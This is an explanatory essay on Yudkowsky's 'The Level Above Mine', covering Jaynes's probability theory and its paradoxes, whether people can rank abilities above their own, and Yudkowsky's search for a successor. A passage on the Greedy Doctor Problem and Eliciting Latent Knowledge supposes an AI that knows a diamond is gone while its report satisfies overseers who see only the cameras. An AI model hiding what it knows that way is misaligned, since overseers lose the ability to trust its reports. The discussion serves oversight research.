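# Yudkowsky's "The Level Above Mine": recognising stronger thinkers and the ability that alignment research needs

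## The 2008 essay and the book by E. T. Jaynes behind it

*The Level Above Mine* is a short autobiographical essay by Eliezer Yudkowsky about ability and how people judge someone more able than themselves. He posted it on the blog Overcoming Bias on 26 September 2008 (*[SEQ RERUN] The Level Above Mine*). At the time, he was a self-taught researcher at the Singularity Institute, a small nonprofit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and was writing roughly a post a day on how to reason well and on what he called Friendly AI.

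Friendly AI was Yudkowsky's term for a self-improving AI that reliably benefits humanity. An AI that can rewrite itself might become far more capable than its makers, so its goals have to be right at the start and stay right through every revision. *The third book of rationality* (2018), a blogger's digest of his writings, describes the field as an effort to align the preferences of artificial general intelligence (AGI, an AI with the full range of human cognitive abilities) with human preferences. The AI would need a utility function (a rule for scoring outcomes) that stays harmless as the system and the world change. Researchers now call this work alignment. Yudkowsky saw it as an unsolved, largely mathematical problem, which is why he compared himself with Jaynes, a master of mathematical argument.

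The essay belongs to "Yudkowsky's Coming of Age", a series about how he gave up his early beliefs about AI. Two follow-up posts, "Competent Elites" and "Above-Average AI Scientists", came directly after it on the blog. The 2015 collection *Rationality: From AI to Zombies* leaves both out and goes straight on to "The Magnitude of His Own Folly", so readers of the book see Yudkowsky rank himself but nobody else. GreaterWrong's *ET Jaynes*, a list of posts from the community site LessWrong, includes a 2022 piece by Ulisse Mini, who tells readers in the title not to fear "the thousand-year-old vampire", an image from the essay's first lines. People still read the essay, and a reading group at Lighthaven, an event venue in Berkeley, took it up in April 2025.

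### The essay in outline

Yudkowsky had lent his copy of *Probability Theory: The Logic of Science*, by the physicist E. T. Jaynes, to an acquaintance, Xiaoguang "Mike" Li. Li read some of it and said that Jaynes was like a thousand-year-old vampire. Vampires in fantasy fiction grow stronger with age, and Yudkowsky knew at once what Li meant. He had enjoyed proofs before, but Jaynes was the first writer whose mathematics gave him a sense of "formidability". He guesses that this was because Jaynes lines up the paradoxes that critics had used against his theory and thoroughly refutes them, or because Jaynes cares about the subject instead of treating it as a game of aesthetics.

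Yudkowsky gave Li credit for noticing, since in his experience people cannot tell apart levels too far above their own. He then asked Li, "Do you get the same sense off me?" Li shook his head, a little awkwardly.

Yudkowsky had not expected a yes. He writes that he aspires to master AI and "reflectivity" (roughly, how a mind reasons about itself) as fully as Jaynes mastered probability, but that he has not yet mastered any subject that well. He can argue forcefully in his field, but that is not the same as writing out the equations and being done. Until he reaches that level, he has to allow that he may have too little native talent or may have spent his best years on the wrong things. His doubt about his talent grew when a friend named the mathematician John Conway as someone brighter. He hopes that some younger reader will overtake him. In the last lines he refuses to say that he can do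 important work anyway, because "that's not how it works".

### Jaynes and probability as extended logic

Edwin T. Jaynes took his doctorate in physics at Princeton in 1950 and became known for recasting statistical mechanics as a problem of inference. His book *Probability Theory* began as notes for lectures at Stanford in 1956, and he was still adding to it four decades later. Drafts circulated long before the book had a publisher, including one labelled "Fragmentary Edition of March 1996" (Jaynes, 1996). Yudkowsky's *Technical Explanation of Technical Explanation* cites a 1996 work by Jaynes. Jaynes died in April 1998, and G. Larry Bretthorst, whom he had asked to finish the book, brought it out in 2003. Bretthorst did not write the missing chapters, because he wanted the work to remain Jaynes's, and he replaced the notes reading "much more coming" with exercises for the reader.

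In the preface Jaynes (2003), in *Probability Theory*, gives his theme as "probability theory as extended logic". Ordinary logic deals with statements that are certainly true or certainly false. Jaynes wanted rules for everything in between, for a reasoner with incomplete information. He built on a theorem of the physicist R. T. Cox: if real numbers represent degrees of plausibility, and the reasoner must be consistent, then only one set of rules is possible, and it is the ordinary rules of probability:

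$$P(AB\mid C)=P(A\mid BC)\,P(B\mid C),\qquad P(A\mid C)+P(\text{not }A\mid C)=1.$$

Here $C$ stands for whatever the reasoner already knows. These rules apply equally to a scientific hypothesis and to the next card in a deck, since they are stated without reference to dice, chance or long runs of repeated trials. Bayes's theorem, the formula for revising a belief in light of new data, follows from the first rule in one line of algebra.

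This is an ambitious claim. If these are the unique consistent rules of reasoning, two people who start from the same information and apply them correctly can never contradict each other, so a single genuine paradox would refute the theory. Critics had proposed several paradoxes, and Jaynes devoted a chapter to them.

### One paradox, worked through

The draft of that chapter, *Paradoxes of Probability Theory* (1994), opens by defining a paradox as "simply an error out of control", one that has fooled so many people that textbooks teach it as truth. Jaynes writes that to remove a paradox, a critic must show that its result is absurd, find the step that breaks the rules, and show that following the rules gives a reasonable answer. The Borel–Kolmogorov paradox is the easiest example to follow.

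A point lies on a globe, and equal areas are equally likely to contain it. Someone then tells you that it lies on the Greenwich meridian, the half-circle from pole to pole. What is the chance that it is within 30 degrees of the equator?

Most people say 1/3, because that stretch covers 60 of the meridian's 180 degrees. But a line has no area, so the chance of landing exactly on it was zero, and conditioning on it directly would mean dividing zero by zero. To get an answer, you have to replace the line with a thin region around it, calculate, and let the region shrink, and there is more than one way to do that.

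Take first a wedge, like a segment of an orange: all points whose longitude is within some small angle of zero. The wedge is broad at the equator and narrows to nothing at the poles, its width at latitude $\lambda$ being proportional to $\cos\lambda$. More of its area therefore lies near the equator. The probability density along the meridian is $\tfrac12\cos\lambda$, and

$$\int_{-30^\circ}^{30^\circ}\tfrac12\cos\lambda\,d\lambda=\sin 30^\circ=\tfrac12 .$$

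The area of a strip of constant width along the meridian is spread evenly along its length, so the density is uniform and the chance is $60/180=1/3$. Neither answer changes however thin the wedge and the strip become, although both regions shrink to the same line.

Jaynes concludes that the question was incomplete and that neither answer is wrong. "The point is on this great circle" does not determine a probability until someone states which limiting process produced the circle, and the symmetry argument for 1/3 rests on the unstated assumption that it was the ribbon. He had watched otherwise competent probabilists argue at professional meetings over which answer was correct. He also shows that on a flat plane, the condition $y=0$ can be the limit of even strips or of wedges that widen with distance from the origin. The wedges multiply the density by $|x|$, and other shapes could multiply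 it by almost any function. A careless calculation can therefore give different answers depending on the choice of variables.

Standard probability theory had resolved the sphere paradox before Jaynes, in different language. Kolmogorov's theory conditions on a measured quantity such as longitude, never on an isolated event of probability zero. Jaynes added a single rule, to do the arithmetic on finite cases first and take the limit last, and applied it to one paradox after another.

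His treatment of the tumbling tetrahedron shows the style best. Someone repeatedly rolls a four-sided die whose faces carry two kinds of particle and their antiparticles, and writes down the results, erasing any neighbouring pair that annihilates. Given the final record, what is the chance that the last roll caused an annihilation? Writers who reasoned directly about an infinite run had reached one bound of at most 1/4 and another of at least 3/4. Jaynes keeps the number of rolls $n$ and the length of the record $y$ finite. After pages of algebra he arrives, to a very close approximation, at

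$$\frac{n-y}{2(n-1)}.$$

Then he points out that the algebra was unnecessary. Each annihilation shortens the record by two, so there were $(n-y)/2$ of them. They could have happened on any of $n-1$ rolls, and we can't tell which from the record, so the answer is $(n-y)/2$ divided by $n-1$.

Formidability, as Yudkowsky means it, is the ability to find a short answer to a question that had kept specialists busy, after which there seems to be nothing left to argue about. Yudkowsky had already adopted Jaynes's method. According to LessWrong's summaries of the 2008 posts, he had argued earlier that year that supposed paradoxes in Bayesian probability usually hide an infinity that was not reached as the limit of a finite calculation. People outside Yudkowsky's circle admired Jaynes too. In *Popper and Jaynes* (2013), the statistician Andrew Gelman recalls the influence of a toy example in which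 Jaynes builds a model of a die from first principles, meets data that contradict it, and expands the model. Gelman had seen very little reasoning of that sort in statistics.

### Where Jaynes went wrong

One commenter under the 2008 post wrote that Jaynes had made at least one notable blunder in Bayesian probability theory, which he could have avoided by following his own rules. The commenter did not name the blunder, but the most likely candidate is the marginalization paradox, which Mervyn Stone and Philip Dawid published in 1972 and Jaynes disputed for the rest of his life.

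It concerns improper priors. A prior is the set of probabilities a reasoner assigns before seeing the data, and an improper one spreads belief over an infinite range so that the total is infinite instead of 1. Bayesians like Jaynes needed such priors to represent complete ignorance. *Statistics with improper posteriors* (2018) returns to Stone and Dawid's original example. Two components fail at random, the first at rate $\theta\phi$ and the second at rate $\phi$. We want to know $\theta$, the ratio of the rates, but not $\phi$. Let $z$ be the second component's lifetime divided by the first's.

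Two Bayesians, $B_1$ and $B_2$, go to work with the same prior $\pi(\theta)$. $B_2$ knows only $z$. $B_1$ knows both lifetimes, and puts a flat improper prior on $\phi$ before averaging it out. They get

$$B_1:\ \frac{\theta\,\pi(\theta)}{(\theta+z)^3}\qquad\qquad B_2:\ \frac{\theta\,\pi(\theta)}{(\theta+z)^2}$$

up to a constant. $B_1$'s answer depends on the data only through $z$, so it looks as if $B_1$ has used exactly what $B_2$ has. Yet they disagree. Suppose $\theta$ is either 1 or 3, with even odds beforehand, and $z$ comes out as 1. Then $B_1$ gives $\theta=1$ a probability of 73% and $B_2$ gives it 57%. A different prior for $B_2$ cannot repair this, because the correction would have to depend on the data.

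Jaynes answered that there was no paradox, because the flat prior on $\phi$ still affects $B_1$'s result. The two are therefore reasoning from different information and should reach different answers. If $\phi$ instead has a prior proportional to $1/\phi$, they agree, which Jaynes took as further evidence that $1/\phi$ is the correct way to express ignorance about a rate. With any proper prior, $B_1$'s answer depends on the actual lifetimes as well as their ratio, so the puzzle does not arise.

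His opponents were not persuaded. Dawid, Stone and Zidek (1996) replied directly to the chapter in *Critique of E. T. Jaynes's "Paradoxes of Probability Theory"*, and a later comment, *Paradox, simple inconsistency, or serious pathology?*, still treats the inconsistency as real. Timothy Wallstrom, a Los Alamos physicist sympathetic to Jaynes, gives the most useful assessment in *The marginalization paradox does not imply inconsistency for improper priors*. He judges that Jaynes was fundamentally right that the trouble came from careless handling of completed infinities, but that Jaynes's technical analysis was "not entirely successful". Jaynes accepted $B_1$'s reasoning and tried to explain the disagreement away. He should have rejected that reasoning, because $B_1$ cancels an infinite quantity from the top and bottom of a fraction.

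The second criticism is more serious, because it applies Jaynes's own lesson from the sphere to his work. Both sides agreed that an improper prior makes sense only as the limit of proper ones, but they took that limit differently. Wallstrom (2007), in *The Marginalization Paradox and the Formal Bayes' Law*, points out that Jaynes held the data fixed while the prior widened. Stone instead required the approximation to be good on average over the data one would expect to see. In an artificial example of Stone's, with a prior that grows exponentially in one direction, Jaynes's limit gives an estimate that is off by a constant amount however far the limit is taken. This happens because the approximation is good only in a region where the data will almost never fall. Stone's kind of limit removes the marginalization paradox, but it seems not to exist for many of the harder problems for which Jaynes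 wanted ignorance priors. Wallstrom therefore concludes that the paradox remains "a serious challenge" to the programme.

"Blunder" may be too strong a word for a position that specialists were still disputing decades later. But the complaint that Jaynes broke his own rules fits well, because he told others to say which limit they meant and then chose one without asking whether it was the right one.

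Jaynes's mastery was real, but it was slower and more fallible than it looked to Yudkowsky and Li on the page. Yudkowsky wrote of "terrifying swift perfection", then conceded in the next sentence that a book gives an author "a chance to show only your best side". That concession matters more than he suggests. *Probability Theory* took some forty years and was still unfinished when Jaynes died, so the swiftness of the printed argument is little evidence of how fast he thought. Jaynes also admits in the paradoxes chapter that he ignored the warnings about infinite sets for many years, until absurd results forced him to see the error.

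## Whether people can recognise ability far above their own

Yudkowsky writes in *The Level Above Mine* that "you can't discriminate between levels too far above your own". His example is a person who once earnestly told him that he was really bright and "ought to go to college". In the comments he adds that this was an ordinary, well-meaning person who saw that he was smart and thought he had the potential for college. Apparently this person's highest category was "college material", which covered everyone from a decent undergraduate to Jaynes.

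The example is weak because "go to college" is ordinary practical advice for a bright person who hasn't gone. Even someone who thought Yudkowsky was the cleverest person alive might have given it.

He then suggests that anything more than about one standard deviation above you may start to blur together, though he calls this "a cool-sounding wild guess". His other posts word the limit differently. "Competent Elites", the follow-up published a day later, puts it at "more than one level above your own", while *Above-Average AI Scientists* says only that it is hard to distinguish the grades above yours. The "more than one level" version could be shown to be wrong if someone defined a level, but "too far" is so vague that it can hardly be wrong.

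People arguing about the rule tend to confuse three abilities: noticing that someone is better than you, ranking two people who are both better than you, and checking that their finished work is correct. Taken literally, the rule limits only ranking. The person who recommended college had noticed that Yudkowsky was bright but could not tell how bright.

### The guess in numbers

Suppose that ability lies on one bell-shaped scale, the same for everybody, and that the blur begins exactly one standard deviation above the judge. A judge at +2 (about 1 person in 44 is higher) can then tell +2.5 from +3, but everyone beyond +3 looks alike. That group is 1 person in 741. The share of it that is above +4 is

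$$\frac{P(Z>4)}{P(Z>3)}=\frac{0.0000317}{0.00135}\approx\frac{1}{43}.$$

| Judge's level | Blur begins at | People in the blur | Share of them above +4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (average) | +1 | 1 in 6 | 1 in 5,000 |
| +1 | +2 | 1 in 44 | 1 in 720 |
| +2 | +3 | 1 in 741 | 1 in 43 |
| +3 | +4 | 1 in 31,600 | all |

A judge at +2 who can't tell people above +3 apart will usually be about right to treat them all as "a bit over +3". Half of them are below about +3.2, and five in six are below +3.5. The serious mistakes concern the rare people at +4 or beyond, which is a problem if the judge is trying to find them. A judge who picked at random from everyone above +3 would choose about 42 people below +4 for each one at +4 or beyond.

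### Cases from the comment thread

Mike Li, who compared Jaynes to a vampire, sensed a difference between Jaynes and Yudkowsky. Taken literally, the guess implies that he could not have done so if both had been more than one standard deviation above him, so Yudkowsky must have been within one standard deviation of Li. The essay does not draw this conclusion. Li may instead have been comparing a polished book with a man in conversation, which would tell us little about how well he could rank minds.

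One commenter offered sport as a counterexample, since people with very little athletic ability can tell a good high-school player from an international one. Another replied that you use your judgment to evaluate athletic ability, and asked what you could use to evaluate your judgment. This reply has some merit, but it would also imply that a beginner can't rank chess grandmasters, because chess is nearly all judgment. A beginner can rank them correctly by looking up who beat whom. Sports fans can also rely on the results of races and matches, without understanding how the winner did it. A third commenter used results to rate acquaintances, looking at how they had done in mathematics and programming contests, hard university courses and entrance exams.

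The rule does better where performance isn't scored. A commenter who plays five or ten instruments reported that non-musicians often take this for genius, while musicians see an amateur with basic proficiency and enough money to buy interesting instruments. This mistake runs in the opposite direction from the college advice, but both could come from failing to tell levels of ability apart. A judge who gives everyone in a wide group the same rating will overrate the people at the bottom and underrate those at the top.

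The comment hardest to reconcile with the numbers above came from Marcello Herreshoff, the friend who had named Conway as brighter than Yudkowsky. Herreshoff pointed out that mathematics was his own strong suit, so if the guess is literally true, great mathematical ability is "the smartest kind of smart" he can detect. This contradicts the assumption of a single scale, because a judge has a different ceiling in each field and will tend to be most impressed by people in the field where that ceiling is highest. A mathematician asked to name the brightest person they know will therefore tend to name another mathematician.

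### Whether anything could count against the rule

Readers of the essay disagreed about how able Yudkowsky is. Several called him the most intelligent person they knew. One, who had managed teams of PhDs for over twenty years, placed him near the top but not at it. Another thought of him as "more or less at my level", give or take a couple of standard deviations. If people cannot recognise ability far above their own, it is easy to dismiss anyone who was unimpressed as too far below him to judge. If that reply is accepted, no criticism from people thought less able than Yudkowsky can count against his standing.

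But the rule as he worded it does not support that answer. Under that rule, people above you are hard to tell apart from one another. A judge at +2 who meets someone at +4 should still see that the person is well above +2. Excusing the unimpressed reader requires a stronger rule, under which people also fail to notice that someone is far above them.

The stronger rule has a price, which some invented numbers make plain. Start with even odds on two possibilities: Yudkowsky is far above a certain reader, or he is about level with them. If he is about level, the reader will say "about my level" 70% of the time and "far above me" the other 30%. If he is far above, a reader who is good at noticing will say "about my level" only 10% of the time. Hearing "about my level" from such a reader is strong evidence, because it is seven times likelier if true:

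$$\frac{0.7}{0.7+0.1}\approx 88\%.$$

Now suppose instead that someone far above looks ordinary half the time. The same report then raises the probability that he is not far above only from 50% to $0.7/(0.7+0.5)\approx58\%$, so it is hardly worth collecting. Praise also becomes weaker evidence. "He is far above me" now raises the probability that he is to $0.5/(0.5+0.3)\approx63\%$, down from $0.9/(0.9+0.3)=75\%$ before. Anyone who discounts the unimpressed readers for this reason has to discount the admirers as well.

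Yudkowsky partly does this. He told an admirer that he hears "you're the brightest person I know" noticeably less often from people who also know John Conway. This correction is sensible because it gives more weight to judges who have met someone near the top. He also applied the rule to his own judgement. He wrote that if there is a level above Jaynes, he may not understand it until he reaches Jaynes's level, and until then it will all look to him like "going to college".

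The rule is a guess that could, in principle, be tested. Judges of known ability would talk with people whose order an outside measure had already settled, then rank them without seeing the results. If judges at +2 reliably ranked the +4s above the +3s, the rule would be wrong. Yudkowsky would be a poor subject because his readers had no agreed measure of his standing to compare their impressions with.

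### "Competent Elites" and judgment by aura

In the follow-up post, "Competent Elites", Yudkowsky is the one judging others' ability, and he describes his surprise that successful people in business were very able. He had expected venture capitalists to be "fools in business suits". Then he heard Steve Jurvetson, a well-known venture capitalist, respond to a talk by the nanotechnology theorist Eric Drexler. Drexler had argued that artificial defences against hostile nanomachines could work like biological immune systems. Jurvetson pointed out that natural viruses face a trade-off between how deadly they are and how well they spread, and that a more connected population suffers larger pandemics. Yudkowsky could check this reasoning because he had been queuing to criticise the same analogy.

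Yudkowsky's judgment of Rodney Brooks rested on much less evidence. Brooks, a roboticist, had directed the MIT AI Lab and was chief technology officer of iRobot. Yudkowsky thought his approach to AI was dreadful. Yet when Brooks spoke at the 2007 Singularity Summit, he "gave off a visible aura of competence", and Yudkowsky put him at Jurvetson's level or higher. Yudkowsky can't say what this was based on. He remembers no stunning insight from the talk and had not spoken with Brooks for long, but Brooks "just came across as... formidable, somehow."

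Yudkowsky ranks people from impressions like these. He places ordinary researchers at an AI conference low, partners at lesser venture capital firms and the few members of Congress he has met in the middle, and hedge-fund people and Jurvetson higher up. He concedes that this is an "extremely biased sample", since he met these people at gatherings whose organisers were the kind to invite him, and talked to the interesting ones. He also suggests that journalists may fail to report how able the elite are because they can't recognise ability that far above their own. Here he is again using the limit on recognition to explain away missing evidence, although he also suggests that nobody wants to hear how able the elite are.

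Commenters criticised how Yudkowsky judged ability. One said he relied almost entirely on an intuitive sense of people as fast and "sparkly", when the question was whether they were more productive by some other measure. Another observed that a chief executive's job is largely to charm and inspire people, so companies select for the ability to appear smart. How would these executives fare if Yudkowsky judged them only by what they had personally written or achieved, as he had judged Jaynes?

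A fair reply to this was that it is hard to fake intelligence in front of someone smarter than you, who may know the subject and recognise where you got your lines. The faker would have to avoid every topic the two have in common. But this reply applies much better to the exchange about viruses than to Brooks's aura. Two other commenters who had seen Jurvetson's talk at the 2007 summit came away with a poor impression. One recalled a nice guy speaking about something he didn't know much about. A reader sympathetic to Brooks's ideas found his papers badly written and supposed that he must come across better in person.

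Yudkowsky himself provides some of the best evidence against treating the aura as a sign of ability. He noted in the comments that the men at one such gathering were noticeably taller than average, so something besides competence probably contributed to the impression they made. In the post, he doubts that Jeff Skilling, the former head of the collapsed energy company Enron, was ever world-class smart, but can "easily visualize him being able to sparkle in conversation". If Skilling could sparkle without that ability, so could others on the ladder. Successful people may still plausibly be brighter than average, and few commenters denied it, but the fine gradations among them are more doubtful.

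### What happens when weak performers grade strong ones

One reader who did not think Yudkowsky was much smarter than them worried that this might be the Dunning–Kruger effect, and could find no way to rule it out. *Unskilled and Unaware of It* (Kruger and Dunning, 1999), the paper that gave the effect its name, includes a fairly direct test of whether people need skill to recognise it in others. Kruger and Dunning gave 84 Cornell undergraduates a 20-question grammar test. Four to six weeks later they brought back 17 students from the bottom quarter and 19 from the top, gave each of them five other students' tests, and asked how many questions each test-taker had answered correctly.

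The correlation between the grades students gave and the true scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. Over the five tests, the weak students' grades were off by a total of 17.4 questions, and the strong students' by 9.2. The weak students may have marked by their own answers. On average they had answered only 9.2 of the 20 questions correctly, so those who marked this way would have taken marks off better papers for correct answers to questions they had got wrong themselves.

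Everyone then looked at their own test again and re-rated themselves. The strong students had assumed that others did about as well as they had. After seeing the other papers, they raised their estimated rank on the test from about the 70th percentile to the 80th, nearer their true position at the 89th. The weak students, who were really at the 10th percentile, moved their estimate from about the 61st to the 65th, a change too small to distinguish from chance.

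Kruger and Dunning recalled a remark by the psychologist Richard Nisbett about his colleague Amos Tversky: the quicker you realised that Tversky was smarter than you, the smarter you must be. Yudkowsky gave Li credit for much the same reason. But the experiment supports a milder claim than Yudkowsky's. A correlation of 0.37 is poor, but the weak students could still tell good papers from bad ones to some extent. The five papers covered the ordinary range of the class, so the experiment could not show whether anyone can rank people of exceptional ability.

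Later work has cast doubt on the wider effect, that the least able overrate themselves the most. If everybody guessed that they were at the 65th percentile, whatever their ability, people at the 10th would overrate themselves by 55 points and people at the 90th would underrate themselves by 25. The famous pattern would appear even though nobody had more insight than anybody else. The limits of the scale exaggerate the pattern, since someone near the bottom has almost no room to guess too low. *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Magnus and Peresetsky, 2022) also treats the pattern as statistical.

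In *Skill and self-knowledge* (2022), McIntosh, Moore and colleagues tested the psychological account with 151 students and graduates. They measured skill on one set of 48 visual puzzles and self-judgment on a separate set of 90, so that a lucky or unlucky run on the first set could not create the effect on the second. After each puzzle in the second set, participants rated how sure they were of their answer. Weak solvers' ratings carried less information about which answers were right, but only because weak solvers had less information to begin with. They used what they had as efficiently as strong solvers did, and they were less confident. McIntosh and colleagues conclude that the classic pattern is a statistical artefact.

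The critics studied how people judge themselves, whereas the recognition limit is about judging others, so their criticism doesn't undermine the grading result. That result comes from only 36 students and barely passes the usual threshold for statistical significance, so it deserves only limited confidence.

### Checking the work when you cannot judge the worker

Hiring an expert raises the same difficulty. In *The Greedy Doctor Problem* (2021), Jan Hendrik Kirchner imagines a rich patient with no medical knowledge who wants a doctor to watch over their health. He asks how the patient should pay the doctor, who knows far more than the patient and cares only about being paid.

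The obvious payment schemes fail. If the patient pays for each illness found, the doctor has a reason to report illnesses that aren't there. Paying for each clean bill of health rewards the doctor for overlooking real illnesses, and a flat fee gives the doctor no reason to look. This is a harsher case than any in Yudkowsky's essay, because the doctor may exploit the fact that the patient can't see what they see, while Jaynes and Conway have no wish to fool anyone. Economists call this kind of situation a principal–agent problem. Kirchner also had in mind Vinge's principle, roughly that whoever builds a more capable agent must approve it without knowing exactly what it will do.

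In January 2022 Kirchner reposted the piece for AI researchers, under a title saying that the Greedy Doctor Problem turns out to be relevant to the problem of Eliciting Latent Knowledge (ELK). The Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, had recently set out the ELK problem. In the standard illustration, an AI guards a diamond in a vault. The AI may know that the diamond is gone while the cameras still show it in place. Its overseers want it to tell them what it knows, but they can reward only answers that look right to them. Kirchner's doctor also reports on a hidden fact, and the post suggests that one can swap the one fact for the other. The overseer needs a way to check the report, but doesn't have to say how intelligent the AI is or whether it is smarter than some other AI.

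In mathematics, people can confirm that a proof is correct even if they could never have produced it, and without judging how clever its author is. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous conjecture about prime numbers. He had found it with the company's AI, Claude ("An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem", Understanding AI, November 2026). The proof was 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The next day, after several independent checks, the Lean community certified it as correct ("Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis", Lean and Mathlib communities, November 2026). People still have to read the statement at the top and agree that it correctly expresses the hypothesis, but that is far less work than following the proof. Nobody has written "this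 patient is healthy" or "the diamond is still there" in a form that a computer could check in the same way.

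## Humility shown in action, and the ambition that goes with it

Mike Li had compared Yudkowsky with Jaynes as a master of his subject. Once Marcello Herreshoff had known Yudkowsky long enough to judge, Yudkowsky asked him instead about natural intelligence, and whether he knew anyone who seemed to have substantially more of it. Herreshoff named John Conway, the Princeton mathematician who invented the Game of Life, whom he had met at a summer mathematics camp. Conway had struck him as having "a tremendous amount of mental horsepower", and he began to describe a problem they had worked on together. "Not what I wanted to hear," Yudkowsky writes in *The Level Above Mine*, because Herreshoff had thought of someone and, worse, that person was "some ultra-famous old guy I can't grab".

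Yudkowsky offers three explanations for why Conway seemed brighter than him. Perhaps Conway only looked brighter because he had mastered many fields of mathematics, while Yudkowsky had mastered nothing so thoroughly and had less to show. Perhaps Conway's brain was specialised in another direction, so he would do better than Yudkowsky at mathematics but worse at AI research. Or perhaps Yudkowsky was "strictly dumber", worse on every dimension, in which case a young Conway could learn the basics and quickly solve problems that had weighed on Yudkowsky for years. He also raises a sadder possibility, that he had the talent but wasted it by spending his youth on setting up the resources to support himself, or on ideas with too little mathematics in them.

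The right response depends on which of these is true. Someone who lacks mastery should study, and someone with a different specialisation can carry on. Someone who is outclassed, or has left it too late, should look for a replacement.

In the comments, Herreshoff himself rejected the worst explanation. He was pretty sure that Yudkowsky would never catch up with Conway in mathematics, but told him he was not strictly dumber "in every respect". Another reader later quoted Herreshoff as placing Yudkowsky "head and shoulders above Conway" in philosophical intuition. These assessments offer limited comfort because, as the commenter Michael Vassar pointed out, a great many people can pick a weighting of a dozen abilities that puts them first and then call that weighting "real intelligence". A successor would also need to beat Yudkowsky only at the abilities the problem requires.

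### What counts as humility

Yudkowsky says he has accepted that he might be outclassed, and he cites the effort he has spent on that possibility as evidence. He was writing partly so that "some younger mind" could read his work and overtake him, and he wanted to show that person how he had succeeded and warn them about his mistakes. He had also given up theories he was fond of when he saw that they fell short of Jaynes's standard. He contrasts this with people who respond to a counterargument by saying that they could of course be wrong, and then do exactly what they had planned.

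In *Hero Licensing*, Yudkowsky (2017) explains why he thinks such admissions are empty. The piece, mostly written in 2014, is an imagined conversation between his 2010 self, a sceptic called Pat Modesto and a masked visitor from 2014. Pat reminds him that being wrong feels just like being right. He replies that people remember this only when they already want to doubt someone, and that it is as easy to say when the other person is right as when they are wrong. A remark that is equally likely in both cases is not evidence for either.

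The essay's test is good, but it can go wrong in both directions. Someone may have a sincere doubt and still be right to change nothing, if the same plan is best either way. Effort can have motives besides humility, since a blog written for a future successor also brings its author readers and supporters, and Yudkowsky says that he was writing "for many reasons". Dropping a favourite theory is better evidence of humility, because it's hard to see what else he gained by it.

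### How much effort a doubt deserves

Some invented numbers show how a doubt should change someone's plans. Suppose that a researcher who works full-time on the problem has a 2% chance of solving it. If a stronger successor exists, a full-time search has a 10% chance of finding that person and getting the problem solved. Both kinds of effort have diminishing returns, so that a quarter of the effort achieves half as much. Let $p$ be the probability that such a successor exists and $x$ the share of time spent searching. While the chances are this small, the total is roughly

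$$2\%\times\sqrt{1-x}\;+\;p\times 10\%\times\sqrt{x},$$

which is greatest when $x/(1-x)=(5p)^2$.

| Probability that a stronger successor exists | Best share of time to spend searching | Chance of success |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 1% | 2.01% |
| 10% | 20% | 2.24% |
| 20% | 50% | 2.83% |
| 50% | 86% | 5.39% |

A researcher who professes a 10% doubt but spends no time on it is not acting on what they say, though at 2% they could carry on almost as before. Dividing effort this way makes sense only if returns diminish. Otherwise, the researcher should put everything into the better option, which at 10% would mean not searching at all. In the comments, Yudkowsky described his own policy as investing "the appropriate amount of effort" in the possibility "without betting the whole farm on it".

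The search did not go well. In 2023 he told an interviewer, "I tried really, really hard to replace myself." He said his blog posts were mainly an instruction manual for "the young Eliezers that I thought must exist", some of them smarter than he was, but "they are not really here". He had also mentored one person for a year, but that did not produce a replacement either. The effort did attract able people. According to *Hero Licensing*, his Harry Potter novel, written to show readers what rational thinking feels like, led at least one International Mathematical Olympiad gold medallist to attend several of MIRI's workshops.

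Yudkowsky's verdict on his search for a replacement deserves some suspicion, because he was looking for people like himself. The 2008 essay had imagined a young Conway, who might have solved the problem without being anything like Yudkowsky. He also has a personal stake in the verdict, since he admits that his pride would suffer if a replacement had arrived.

Several readers in 2008 thought this pride was a bad motive. One asked whether Yudkowsky wanted Friendly AI to be achieved, or only to be achieved by him. Another argued that if someone else saved the universe, he shouldn't mind and could go back to writing science fiction. Yudkowsky answered that of course he wanted someone smarter to take over, for selfish reasons as well as altruistic ones. He was scared, wanted a vacation and felt a bit isolated. Being replaced would still be "a severe blow to my ego". He compared finishing a hard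 race with winning a gold medal, and said he wanted both of these separate pleasures. He said only the work itself could keep him going for years, but pride could keep him going for the next minute, and he would take any motivation he could get short of outright evil.

That answer seems reasonable about his conduct. He published his ideas for anyone to use, which would be odd if he mainly wanted to stay ahead. The objection is stronger against his judgement of other people, because wanting to be the best could mislead him without his noticing.

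### Jaynes's level and the "sheer blank wall"

Despite his doubts, Yudkowsky wants to master AI and reflectivity as thoroughly as Jaynes mastered his own subject, and he thinks they may be harder. In *Above-Average AI Scientists* he regrets having aimed lower when he was young. He compared himself with other people who said they were going to build AGI, and "ended up way too impressed with myself". He thinks he should have compared himself with Peter Norvig, Google's research director, or tried to reach Jaynes's level.

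But Jaynes is still a human standard, and a problem may be too hard for someone of his ability. In *The Magnitude of His Own Folly*, posted four days after the essay, Yudkowsky (2008) drops the comparison with people. He describes looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising that, if they were coherent enough to do anything, they would have killed everyone. He noticed two ways to make this easier to accept. He could say that he had almost destroyed the world, which would have made him feel important, or that he had never written the code, although he had fully intended to.

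Yudkowsky saw that he had avoided changing his mind for six years, and that he had to stop and say "I'm not ready." Saying this meant losing credit in AGI research, where people were respected for writing code, or at least for being ready to write it once they had funding. He had also been reassuring himself that his project was better than its rivals, but he now understood that he was "not being graded on a curve", because even the best project in the world could fail and everyone could die as a result.

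Shane Legg, who co-founded DeepMind two years later, disagreed in the comments. He thought that anyone who tried to solve Friendliness without a concrete AGI design would probably miss important things. He also expected Friendliness to take longer to solve than the first powerful AGI would take to build, so a group that insisted on solving it first was unlikely to win the race or affect the future of humanity. Yudkowsky replied that solving Friendliness could not be separated from building AGI, because "do the right thing" is not a module that someone can add to an AI later. He wrote that you won't see what the problem requires until you can forget your rivals and the time pressure. Vladimir Nesov added that arriving sooner is pointless unless you know that your plan leads somewhere good.

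Legg's forecast has held up well, since companies, including his own, built powerful systems while the alignment problem remained unsolved. But this doesn't answer Nesov, because being first with an unsafe system isn't an achievement. Legg's case for speed also depends on the claim that people learn how to make AI safe by building it, which he only begins to argue in his remark about concrete designs.

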